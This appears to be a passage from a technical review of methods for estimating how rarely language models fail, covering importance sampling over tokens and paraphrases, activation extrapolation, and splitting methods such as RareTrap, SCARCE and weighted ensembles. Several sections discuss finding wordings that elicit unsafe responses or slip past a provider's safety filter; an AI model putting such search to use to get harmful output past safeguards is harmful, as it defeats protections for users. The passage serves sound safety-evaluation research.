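Both of their importance samplers draw inputs from a proposal $q$ that favors the target token, then weight each success by $p(x)/q(x)$. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes the probability of each token at each position. The gradient of the target's logit gives a linear approximation of how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. The average of this gradient over many inputs is the token's score, $s_i(x_i)$, and the proposal is

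$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right).$$

Here $T$ is a setting of the sampler, unrelated to the temperature used to generate the model's responses. Lowering $T$ moves the proposal away from $D$ and concentrates it on high-scoring tokens.

The scores are averages over inputs from the proposal, which depends on the scores, so the method alternates between updating the two. It starts with every score at zero, which makes the first proposal identical to $D$. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 inputs, computes their gradients, and updates a moving average of the scores that gives older rounds less weight. Each round yields an importance-sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the mean across rounds. Every estimate is unbiased because a round's proposal depends only on earlier rounds.

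The method can't represent interactions between tokens. For example, if the target ranks first only when the last two input tokens match, separate probabilities for the two positions can't capture that rule.

### A random walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target's logit, so its proposal does reflect interactions:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

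Drawing from this distribution directly would require a sum over all possible inputs. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the sum by taking a random walk that, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to $q$. At each step, the algorithm picks a random position, computes the gradient there and uses it to draw a replacement token. If $\phi(x'|x)$ is the probability of suggesting the new input $x'$ from the current input $x$, the walk moves to $x'$ with probability

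$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x|x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'|x)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at $x$. The unknown constant in $q$ cancels in the ratio. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048.

The importance weights still require the constant, which they estimate from the same samples. Substituting their formula for it gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x_j)=t]}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}},$$

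the share of the total weight that belongs to successes. The denominator depends mostly on inputs with low logits, which are common under $D$ but rare on the walk. If $T$ were so low that the walk never left the successful inputs, the estimate would be 1, however rare the event. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error came from other steps. They chose $T$ from nine values by testing each on 100 more common tokens, with rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$.

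### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't search for inputs. It relies on the last step of the model's computation, which multiplies a vector of 512 activations by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Whether the target ranks first therefore depends only on this vector. The method has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from $D$ and record the vector for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that every component has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two components are correlated.
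3. Choose a direction and split each whitened vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations for which the target ranks first.

With $n = 65{,}536$, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that put the target first form a single interval, so the computer can sort the $a$ values once and count how many fall inside instead of checking each vector.

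The gain over ordinary sampling is greatest when $a$ and $b$ contribute equally to the event. Wu and Hilton give an example with two normally distributed components and an event of probability $p$. If only one component matters, the method needs about $1/p$ samples, the same as ordinary sampling. It needs about $p^{-1/2}$ if they matter equally and about $p^{-5/9}$ if one matters twice as much as the other. For $p = 10^{-8}$, these come to 100 million, 10,000 and about 28,000 samples. Since $b$ has 511 dimensions and $a$ has one, the direction for $a$ must be unusually important. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the target rank first.

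Recombining the parts assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target ranks first only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme for one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 will have an extreme $a$ and about 6.6 an extreme $b$. Both parts will then be extreme in about 43 of the $65{,}536^2$ synthetic vectors, which gives an estimate of $10^{-8}$. This is correct if the parts are independent. But if 1% of the inputs with an extreme $a$ also have an extreme $b$, the true rate is $10^{-6}$, a hundred times higher, and if no input has both, the true rate is zero. The correlation can be zero in all three cases, because it is an average over all inputs and nearly all of them are ordinary. A sample of 65,536 inputs would seldom contain one with both parts extreme.

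### Results on three small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they ran $2^{32}$ random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get reference rates, then randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer one. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ model calls per token. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

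The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The loss is 0 for an exact estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. A loss of 1.5 means the estimate is about four times too low or eleven times too high, and a loss of 2.5 means it is about five times too low or 32 times too high.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
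| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling. The second row is a simple baseline that measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, and assumes this gap is normally distributed.

Input search did better than QLD on average, and the random walk did best on the largest model. ITGIS did worse on models with more layers, probably because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function of the input tokens. Results varied widely between distributions, so a tester couldn't tell in advance which method to trust on a new one. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 for the prompt with gaps, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. For Spanish words, the random walk had a loss of 2.19, worse than both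 ITGIS (1.66) and QLD (1.77).

These losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates of the other tokens, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't know any true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. Both input-search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to dependence that remains after whitening. The reference rates are also uncertain for such rare tokens. A token with a rate of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, so its reference rate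 has a relative error of about 48%.

Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levelled off below that of the input-search methods even with many more samples, which suggests that the independence assumption is the cause. But QLD needs much less compute when there are many events to estimate, because it uses the same 65,536 activation vectors for all 256 target tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS have to start again for each one.

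### Failures that no search finds

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation methods, because an input search can count only the failures it finds, and its estimate is zero if it finds none. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be infeasible to reverse. No practical search could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

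They also hope to train models to lower the estimated probability. With an input search, this is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause failures and train on them. Training with an activation estimate might reduce failures that no search has found.

The hash example is favorable because cryptographers design hash functions to look random. There is no similar reason to expect the activations behind a refusal to combine independently. An activation estimate also doesn't provide a failing input that a person could inspect, and Parulekar and Liu warn that extreme activations may not correspond to any real text.

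*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents algorithms that estimate, without sampling, the expected output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. According to Parulekar and Liu, these algorithms can outperform Monte Carlo, including on some rare events. Trained language models have far more structure than these networks.

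### Later studies with other inputs

Several later studies also estimate rare events over random inputs, but none of those discussed here uses natural paraphrases of a request. Parulekar and Liu kept the random-token benchmark and proposed applying splitting to activations. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, sped up the random walk by using a quick gradient test to discard poor candidate inputs before running the full model. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model, both the original walk and the faster one gave estimates far from the true rates. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with the same budget of $2^{16}$ calls, the walk rarely reached the inputs that mattered.

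In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models get school mathematics problems wrong. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by filling in slots for names and numbers. Their proposal distribution has a separate set of probabilities for each slot. They tuned it over ten rounds with the cross-entropy method, which shifts probability toward values that appear in failures. They then mixed in the original distribution, at a share between 10% and 50%, to limit the importance weights.

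The method worked best when failures were concentrated. For one model and template, a single value in one slot accounted for 81% of the failures, and the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. The reduction was 17-fold for the next best pair of model and template, and less than threefold for many others.

The large saving also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They sampled several answers to each problem and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which removes most random errors. In the best case, the saving was 156-fold with 16 votes, 2.75-fold with eight and almost nothing with four. They warn that the method may help less with a single answer. In safety testing, one unsafe response is a failure even if most responses would be safe, so the large saving may not carry over. The error rates were also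 higher than "five nines" (99.999% reliability, or a 0.001% error rate) suggests. On one template, the three models had error rates between 0.025% and 0.061%.

Changing the numbers in a problem changes the problem, so these versions aren't paraphrases either. The inputs in Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, are even further from ordinary language. A fixed procedure turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues then use splitting to estimate how often a target model produces extremely long or repetitive output. The choice of surrogate had a large effect on the estimates. For one Nemotron model, the estimated rate of responses of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.545 when the target was its own surrogate and 0.0093 when the surrogate was a small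 Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to safety testing. It estimates the probability of a jailbreak over a mixture of harmless and adversarial queries by applying splitting to a guard model's activations. Where at least one query in 1,000 was adversarial, its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be considerably larger. The mixture covers many different requests, so the result doesn't show how the rate varies across wordings of any one of them.

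### One weight for the wording and one for the response

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, suggests that the input distribution could be the output of another generative model, which for paraphrases would be a rewriter. The estimator derived below combines importance sampling over wordings with importance sampling over responses, but none of the studies above tested it.

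Let $D(x)$ be the probability of the wording $x$ under the reference distribution, $p(y|x)$ the target model's probability of giving the response $y$ to it, and $h(x,y)$ the judge's label, 1 or 0. The tester draws a wording from a proposal $g(x)$ and then a response from a proposal $q(y|x)$. Multiplying and dividing by both proposals gives

$$\mu = \sum_x D(x)\sum_y p(y|x)\,h(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g,\;y\sim q(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{g(x)}\cdot\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\cdot h(x,y)\right].$$

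The estimate is the average of the expression in brackets over $n$ independent pairs. It is unbiased if the support condition holds for pairs of wording and unsafe response. The response proposal could be a more compliant version of the target, as in Angell et al.

If the tester has an ideal response proposal for every wording, the best wording proposal is proportional to $D(x)\,e(x)$. If the tester samples ordinary responses from the target, it is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{e(x)}$, because the tester must also allow for random variation in the labels. The table gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10% in the earlier example of 10,000 wordings with an average rate of $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

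| Wordings from | Responses from | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Target model | 4.8 million |
| Reference distribution | Ideal proposal | 910,000 |
| Ideal proposal | Target model | 34,000 |
| Ideal proposal | Ideal proposal | 1 |

Choosing wordings better helps far more here than choosing responses better, because one wording accounts for 95% of the risk. The ideal proposal in the third row would pick that wording in about 11% of draws, instead of one in 10,000. If all wordings had the same rate, a wording proposal would not help, and any gain would have to come from the responses.

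The ideal proposals require knowing the rates already, so in practice a tester has to learn $g$ from a search. If the search misses the worst wording, the estimate will usually be about 20 times too low, as in the test of 1,000 wordings. Mixing in some draws from the reference distribution, as Kim and colleagues do, rarely finds the missed wording. If a tenth of the 34,000 draws came from the reference distribution, those draws would have about a 7% chance of including an unsafe response to the worst wording.

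### Knowing the probability of a wording

The wording weight requires $D(x)$, which for separate draws is the product of the rewriter's token probabilities. Computing it takes more computation than in the random-token benchmark, where replacing a token changes only one factor. In a rewriter's text, replacing a token also changes the probability of every later token, so each step of a random walk requires a full pass through the rewriter.

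A check that each rewrite still makes the same request is easy to add. The reference distribution becomes the rewriter's distribution restricted to texts that pass, with each text's probability divided by the pass rate. Most rewrites should pass, so a few thousand are enough to estimate that rate.

If the rewriter makes hidden choices before writing the final text, such as picking a style or writing out some reasoning, the probability of that text is a sum over all the choices that could have led to it. The tester can avoid computing this sum by including the probabilities of the hidden choices in the weight. The estimate stays unbiased, but the weight has more factors and usually varies more.

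A template would be simpler. Ten slots with six interchangeable phrases each would give about 60 million wordings, all with known probabilities. The tester could use the cross-entropy method to find which phrases lead to failures, and could check beforehand that all combinations express the same request. The estimate would apply only to wordings that fit the template, which excludes most of what real users write.

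### Many texts with one meaning

A risky way of phrasing a request usually has variants that differ in punctuation, word order or synonyms. If there are a million variants, each with a probability of $10^{-12}$ under $D$, their total probability is $10^{-6}$. A search that finds only one of them has found a real failure but accounts for only a millionth of the risk from that phrasing.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the required probability ratios. But red teams can stop once they find a prompt that works, while an estimator has to cover all the variants, roughly in proportion to their probability under $D$. This difference limits how directly testers can reuse red-teaming tools.

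### Staying within the request

Replacing one token at a time works for random strings, but in an ordinary sentence most replacements break the grammar or change the request. The resulting texts have very low probability under $D$, so the walk would reject nearly every step.

In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite the whole text at each step. They use this method to control the properties of generated text, not to estimate failure rates, but it would suit a walk through paraphrases. The acceptance rule requires the probability of rewriting the old text as the new one and the probability of the reverse. As an alternative to a walk, *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models* describes a sampler that produces independent draws and estimates how closely they match the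 desired distribution. The paper includes a test on paraphrase generation.

The wording probabilities cancel if every suggested text is a fresh draw from $D$. The acceptance ratio then reduces to $\exp\bigl((s(x')-s(x))/T\bigr)$, where $s(x)$ is the score that guides the walk, so the tester needs no token probabilities from the rewriter. But the walk discovers bad wordings no faster than plain sampling, since all its suggestions also come from $D$.

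Searching over wordings also makes errors in the meaning check more harmful. A search guided by the model's probability of answering will drift toward milder requests that the check wrongly passes, as picking the worst of 25 rewrites does on a smaller scale. A check that is rarely wrong about random rewrites could therefore be wrong about many of the texts the search selects.

### Multiplying the weights

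Using two weights also reduces precision. If the wording weight and the response weight vary independently among the unsafe pairs, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the total, is the product of the fractions for each weight alone. For example, if each weight alone would reduce 1,000 unsafe responses to the equivalent of 100, both together would reduce them to the equivalent of 10. The loss is greater if large weights tend to coincide, for instance because the wordings that $g$ undersamples also lead to the kinds of response that $q$ undersamples.

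It may therefore be better to use only one of the weights. Once a search has found wordings with rates of a few percent or more, the tester can measure those rates with ordinary responses, and the response weight adds variance for little benefit. If a request's wordings all have similar, very low rates, the tester could draw wordings directly from $D$ and weight only the responses.

### Activation extrapolation for paraphrases

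QLD would avoid most of these difficulties because, as ARC notes, it requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. A tester could record the activations for 65,536 ordinary paraphrases without knowing their probabilities or constructing a proposal distribution.

Defining the event is harder, since QLD estimates how often a single token ranks first. A tester could apply it to each token that might begin an answer instead of a refusal and add up the estimates, since only one token can rank first for a given input. But the total would estimate how often greedy decoding starts with such a token, which isn't the rate of unsafe responses, because some responses that start that way are harmless and others begin with a refusal and then help anyway.

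The independence assumption might also be more or less accurate for paraphrases of one request than for random tokens. A tester could check this on wordings and tokens with rates near $10^{-3}$, where ordinary sampling gives a reliable estimate for comparison, but agreement there wouldn't guarantee accuracy at $10^{-8}$.

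## Splitting a rare event into less rare steps

Splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones and needs no proposal distribution. Studies have applied it to several kinds of language-model failure, but none discussed here applied it to paraphrases of a single request.

### A product of conditional probabilities

Suppose that every wording $x$ has a score $s(x)$ that measures how close the target model comes to failing on it, and that a score of at least $b$ counts as a failure. Choose rising thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m = b$, and let $F_j$ be the set of wordings that score at least $b_j$. Every wording in $F_j$ is also in $F_{j-1}$, so

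$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\,|\,F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m\,|\,F_{m-1}).$$

If there are five factors of one tenth each, the product is $10^{-5}$. An event that happens one time in ten is easy to count. The difficulty is getting enough wordings from inside $F_{j-1}$, where ordinary draws rarely land. Splitting gets them by making small changes to wordings that are already there:

1. Draw 1,000 wordings from the reference distribution, $D$, and score them.
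2. Set the threshold so that the top tenth pass, and keep those 100.
3. Refill the set to 1,000 by making nine small random moves in a row from each kept wording. If a move would take the score below the threshold, stay put and count the current wording again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the set are failures.

After $k$ thresholds, with $n_F$ failures among the last 1,000 wordings, the estimate is $0.1^k \times n_F/1{,}000$.

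After the moves, the wordings must also have the same distribution as draws from $D$ with everything below the threshold discarded. The Metropolis–Hastings rule from the previous section ensures this in the long run if the tester uses $D$ in place of $q$.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced this version, called subset simulation, in 2001 for structural reliability, the study of how likely buildings and other structures are to fail. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied a closely related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks in 2019. Parulekar and Liu report that Webb's team tested the robustness of vision models by taking random steps through the space of images. Images suit the method because a pixel, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount.

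### Five steps of one tenth

At a rate of $10^{-5}$, the algorithm sets four thresholds and finds about 100 failures in its fifth set of wordings, so the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.1$. The first set requires 1,000 new wordings and each of the four refills requires 900, for a total of 4,600.

If the wordings in each set were independent, each factor would have a squared relative error of $(1-0.1)/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. The squared errors add up to 0.045 over five steps, a relative error of about 21%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 2.2 million draws for the same error, nearly 500 times as many as splitting. The advantage grows as the rate falls, because each factor of ten adds only one more step. A rate of $10^{-8}$ takes 7,300 wordings for a relative error of 27%, compared with about 1.4 billion ordinary draws.

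In practice the error is larger, because wordings a few moves apart resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. If this tripled the variance in each of the four refilled sets, the relative error at $10^{-5}$ would rise to 34%. Plain Monte Carlo would then need about 190 times as many samples for the same error, down from almost 500 times. Each set is also generated from the one before, so errors in different steps tend to go in the same direction and cancel less. For a rate of $10^{-5}$, Wang and colleagues allow 20,000 samples per step and about 100,000 in total, which is still a hundredth of what plain Monte Carlo needs for a relative error of 10%.

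In the worst case, the chain never moves. The first refill then consists of 100 wordings with ten copies each, the second of ten wordings with 100 copies each, and the third of a single wording. Such a run can't find a wording better than the best of the original 1,000.

### What splitting needs from paraphrases

Splitting first requires a score that rises before a failure occurs. The judge's label doesn't work because, at a rate of $10^{-5}$, the first 1,000 labels will almost always all be "safe", so there is no top tenth to keep. A judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 is little better if nearly every refusal gets a zero. Eshra and colleagues, whose method appears below, warn that ties in the score can bias the estimate. In two of their runs, the threshold failed to rise from one step to the next, and they report no probability for either run.

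A better candidate is the log-probability that the target model begins its response with an answer instead of a refusal. It varies smoothly even between wordings whose failure rates are $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. However, it requires access to token probabilities and can miss unsafe responses that begin with a refusal.

Splitting on such a score gives the share of wordings above a threshold, which isn't the average rate, $\mu$. But the thresholds divide the wordings into bands, and

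$$\mu = \sum_j \Pr(\text{band } j)\;\mathbb{E}[e(x)\,|\,\text{band } j].$$

The tester can estimate the mean rate in each band by sampling responses to the wordings in it. In the earlier example of 10,000 wordings, one wording with a rate of 0.2 accounts for 95% of the average. If the score ranked this wording first and rose gradually among the others, the tester would find it in four steps, after scoring 3,700 wordings. The tester could then roughly estimate its rate from a few dozen responses.

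Alternatively, the tester can treat a wording and one sampled response to it as a single item, and draw a new response after every move. This estimates $\mu$ directly, but the score has to come from the response, so it must rate some refusals as closer to a failure than others.

Splitting also needs a move that changes the wording slightly, keeps the request the same and respects $D$. As explained in the previous section, replacing single tokens usually breaks the grammar, and using a model's rewrites requires the probability of the reverse rewrite.

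*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a move that cuts a model's response at a random point and has the model write the rest again. The same move would work on wordings if $D$ is the output distribution of a language-model rewriter. Let $a$ be the part before the cut, $c$ the old ending and $c'$ the new one. The probability of the old wording is $D(a)D(c|a)$, and the probability of proposing the new ending is $D(c'|a)$. Swapping $c$ and $c'$ doesn't change the product of these two probabilities, so the acceptance ratio is exactly 1, provided that the choice of cut doesn't depend on the ending. The tester doesn't need token probabilities, only a rewriter that can continue a partial text.

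The later the cut, the smaller the change. The drawback is that the opening words can't change unless everything after them changes too.

Each new wording must also pass the check that it still makes the original request. After four refills, a wording may be 36 moves away from its ancestor in the first set. Any milder requests that the check wrongly passes will accumulate in the top bands.

### A request with isolated failures

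Suppose decoding is greedy and a request fails for one wording in 100,000 under $D$. The failing wordings have nothing in common, and any small change to one of them gives a refusal with a low score.

In 99% of runs, the first 1,000 draws contain no failing wording. The algorithm moves toward the highest-scoring refusals, which are not near the failures, and never finds one. In the other 1%, the first set contains one failing wording, which survives every cut because it has the top score. All proposed changes to it are rejected, so the set contains ten copies of it after the first refill and 100 after the second. Those 100 copies are a tenth of the set, and the run stops with an estimate of $0.1^2 \times 0.1 = 10^{-3}$.

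Plain Monte Carlo would have given the same estimate from the first 1,000 draws. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but the refills did not improve it, because the score did not indicate that the failure was near and the moves could not reach it.

A mixture of isolated and connected failures is more dangerous. Suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-5}$, and a tenth of it, $10^{-6}$, comes from a family of similar wordings that the score leads to, while the rest comes from isolated wordings. About 99% of runs will then give an estimate near $10^{-6}$, which is ten times too low. Because these estimates are so similar, repeating the run won't reveal the problem.

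Failures that are far apart don't cause this problem if each is surrounded by a wide region of raised scores. If such a region covers 1% of wordings, about ten of the first 1,000 sampled will fall inside it, and some of those should lead to the failure.

Nobody has measured which description fits paraphrases of harmful requests. In Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita's experiment on harmless prompts, the refusal rate hardly changed unless the replaced word was influential. This suggests that failing wordings often have failing neighbors, but that changing a single word can determine whether the model fails. A tester could check by taking failing wordings found by another method, applying the moves to them and recording how quickly the score falls.

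### RareTrap and prompts made from random numbers

Eshra and colleagues meet both needs by choosing inputs and events that suit the method. Their framework, RareTrap (September 2026), requires only sending prompts and reading responses. It builds each 40-token string from 200 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. For each position in the string, a fixed transformation maps these numbers to a point in the surrogate model's token-embedding space, and the token nearest that point fills the position.

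Each move adds a small random amount to each number instead of editing the text, applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule for the normal distribution, and runs the target model on the resulting string. The distribution of the numbers is known exactly, so the method does not have to compute the probability of a text. But most of the strings are gibberish, and neighboring strings do not share a request.

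The events are responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. Length is a nearly ideal score because it takes many values and rises well before the threshold. The table shows three of the length results, all with the same small Qwen model as the surrogate.

| Target model | Successive thresholds (tokens) | Estimated rate | Prompts run |
|---|---|---|---|
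| GPT-5.4 | 3,706, then 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 330, 562, then 20,000 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 878, 1,719, 8,118, then 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 ordinary prompts would have produced about one failure, giving a relative error of about 90%. Splitting could reduce the error to 17% if its samples were independent. For GPT-5.4, the same number of ordinary prompts would have given an error of about 20%, and splitting could reduce it to 12% at best, so the gain is small.

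Most of the events were even more common than that. RareTrap made 40 estimates for ten open-weight models and a few more for two commercial ones. In 16 of the 40, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the event, so the algorithm stopped without splitting. The lowest estimate for any model was about $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four cases and compared the results with plain Monte Carlo. The average of the five runs always fell inside the 95% interval from plain Monte Carlo, as did most individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates these comparisons cover. The results support the algorithm at rates around one in a thousand, for a score that rises smoothly. It is less obvious how to measure progress toward an unsafe response when a model refuses.

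Conditioning also changed the sample for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts but only about 30% of those at the fourth step, because a blocked prompt can't produce a long response. Splitting over paraphrases would similarly concentrate on wordings that get past any input filter, which is correct if the tester wants the failure rate of the whole system, including the filter.

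### SCARCE and the judge's hidden states

Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE (June 2026), computes a score from the internal activations of the judge, Llama Guard, as it reads responses from Llama-3.1-8B. A small network compresses these activations to 64 numbers. The score is the position along the direction in which the compressed activations vary most, so it still varies among responses that the judge would label safe.

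A high score isn't the same as a failure, which they define as a response that the judge considers unsafe with a probability above 0.80. SCARCE therefore estimates the probability of a high score and corrects it afterwards. Let $A$ be the event that the score passes the threshold and $T$ a true failure. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(T) = \Pr(A)\,\frac{\Pr(T\,|\,A)}{\Pr(A\,|\,T)}.$$

For example, suppose that $2 \times 10^{-5}$ of queries pass the threshold, that half of these are failures, and that those failures are a quarter of all failures. The corrected rate is $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The tester must estimate the two conditional probabilities from labelled examples, and so needs some failures in advance.

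The test data covered 2,016 behaviors, about half of them harmful. For each behavior, an attacking model kept revising its prompt over a 20-turn conversation. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the turn. To make failures rare, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a small share of users are attackers, and multiplied the success rate by that share. With one attacker in 1,000 users, the failure rate is between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$.

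The mean error of 2.6% reported earlier is far smaller than the 27.9% uncertainty in the reference rates. The rarity also comes entirely from the assumed share. A tester who knows that share can measure the attack's success rate by plain Monte Carlo and multiply the two, which is how Wang and colleagues computed the reference rates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can find failures that ordinary testing would miss.

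The result also depended heavily on the score. The six types they tried had mean errors of 2.6%, 2.8%, 17%, 57%, 115% and about 4,000%. The type with the 57% error had worked well on images of handwritten digits. Estimates from a bad score stayed about 30% too low whether they used 20,000 samples or 500,000. They propose a rule for choosing a score without a reference rate, but six types are too few to test it properly.

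Part of the difficulty is that harmless queries vastly outnumber the others. If $\eta$ is the share of attackers, and $P_h$ and $P_b$ are the shares of attacks and harmless queries that pass the score's threshold, the harmless queries inflate the estimate by a relative amount

$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\cdot\frac{P_b}{P_h}.$$

Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 10% of attacks pass. If one harmless query in 10,000 also passes, the estimate doubles.

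Wang and colleagues also tried the score on a different style of attack. With the correction learned from the original attacks, the estimate was about 42% too low. Relearning the correction from labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%. They could therefore reuse the score's direction, but had to relearn its relation to true failures. The same could happen between two rewriters, so a tester who changes $D$ should expect to label some new failures.

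### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) use Wu and Hilton's benchmark of random token strings, in which the event is that a small transformer ranks a chosen token first. The score is the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest other logit, so it reaches zero exactly when the event occurs. The moves change the vector of activations just before the final layer rather than any text, and each one takes far less compute than running the full model.

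The drawback is that nobody knows the exact distribution of these vectors. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a Student's t distribution for each coordinate, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal curve does. In matched tuning runs, normal curves typically gave a loss five times as high. The fit still treats the coordinates as independent, an assumption it shares with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the method that recombines parts of activations. Here, though, the assumption is part of an explicit model that a tester can replace with a better one.

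For rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, the estimates centered closer to the truth than QLD's, which tend to be too high. But they varied more from token to token than QLD's did, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates, which were for strings of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution, not to chains that moved too little. Which method ranks first depends on the loss function, and one that heavily penalizes underestimates favors QLD.

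A tester could fit the same kind of distribution to the activations from a few thousand paraphrases, and would then not need a move that edits text. But as with QLD, the event would be a single token, and the highest-scoring vectors might not match any real wording.

### Splitting the response as the model writes it

Researchers can also apply splitting to one fixed wording by treating the response as a path and copying promising beginnings. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) do this with weighted ensembles, a technique from molecular simulation. The target model generates many responses in parallel, each with a weight. At set points, the algorithm sorts the partial responses into groups and gives every group about the same number of continuations while keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

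Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial responses are in one group and 10 are in another. Each response has a weight of 0.001, so the groups' total weights are 0.99 and 0.01. After the adjustment, each group has 500 responses, with weights of 0.00198 in the first group and 0.00002 in the second. The final estimate is the total weight of the unsafe responses. It is unbiased for any grouping because the target model generates every token and copying never changes a group's total weight.

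The grouping does affect the precision. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic stories at a rate of about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and each run used 14,336 samples. The table compares the gain over plain Monte Carlo in the number of samples needed for the same precision.

| Grouping of partial stories | Gain |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score so far | 0.38 |
| By hidden states at first, then by score | Up to 2.16 |

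Grouping by score alone did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The opening of a story rarely contains anything toxic, so its score is a poor predictor of how the story will end. The model's hidden states are a better predictor at that stage.

The best gain is only about twofold. The estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, larger than the rate itself. For the best groupings, the averages over 40 runs were within 1% to 4% of the reference, but an average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, so the close agreement was partly luck.

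Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Their best version was off by 14% and 16% for two categories with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, and by 26% for a category with a rate of 0.25%. At the two higher rates, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as plain Monte Carlo estimates would. At the lowest rate, they varied about half as much, but this is weak evidence because there were only five runs.

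Weighted ensembles have the clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes. Importance sampling with a proposal tuned to the old definition underestimated the rate of milder toxic stories by 58%. The weighted ensembles that used hidden states estimated this rate to within about 2% by reusing their old samples. They had never steered the model toward one type of toxic story.

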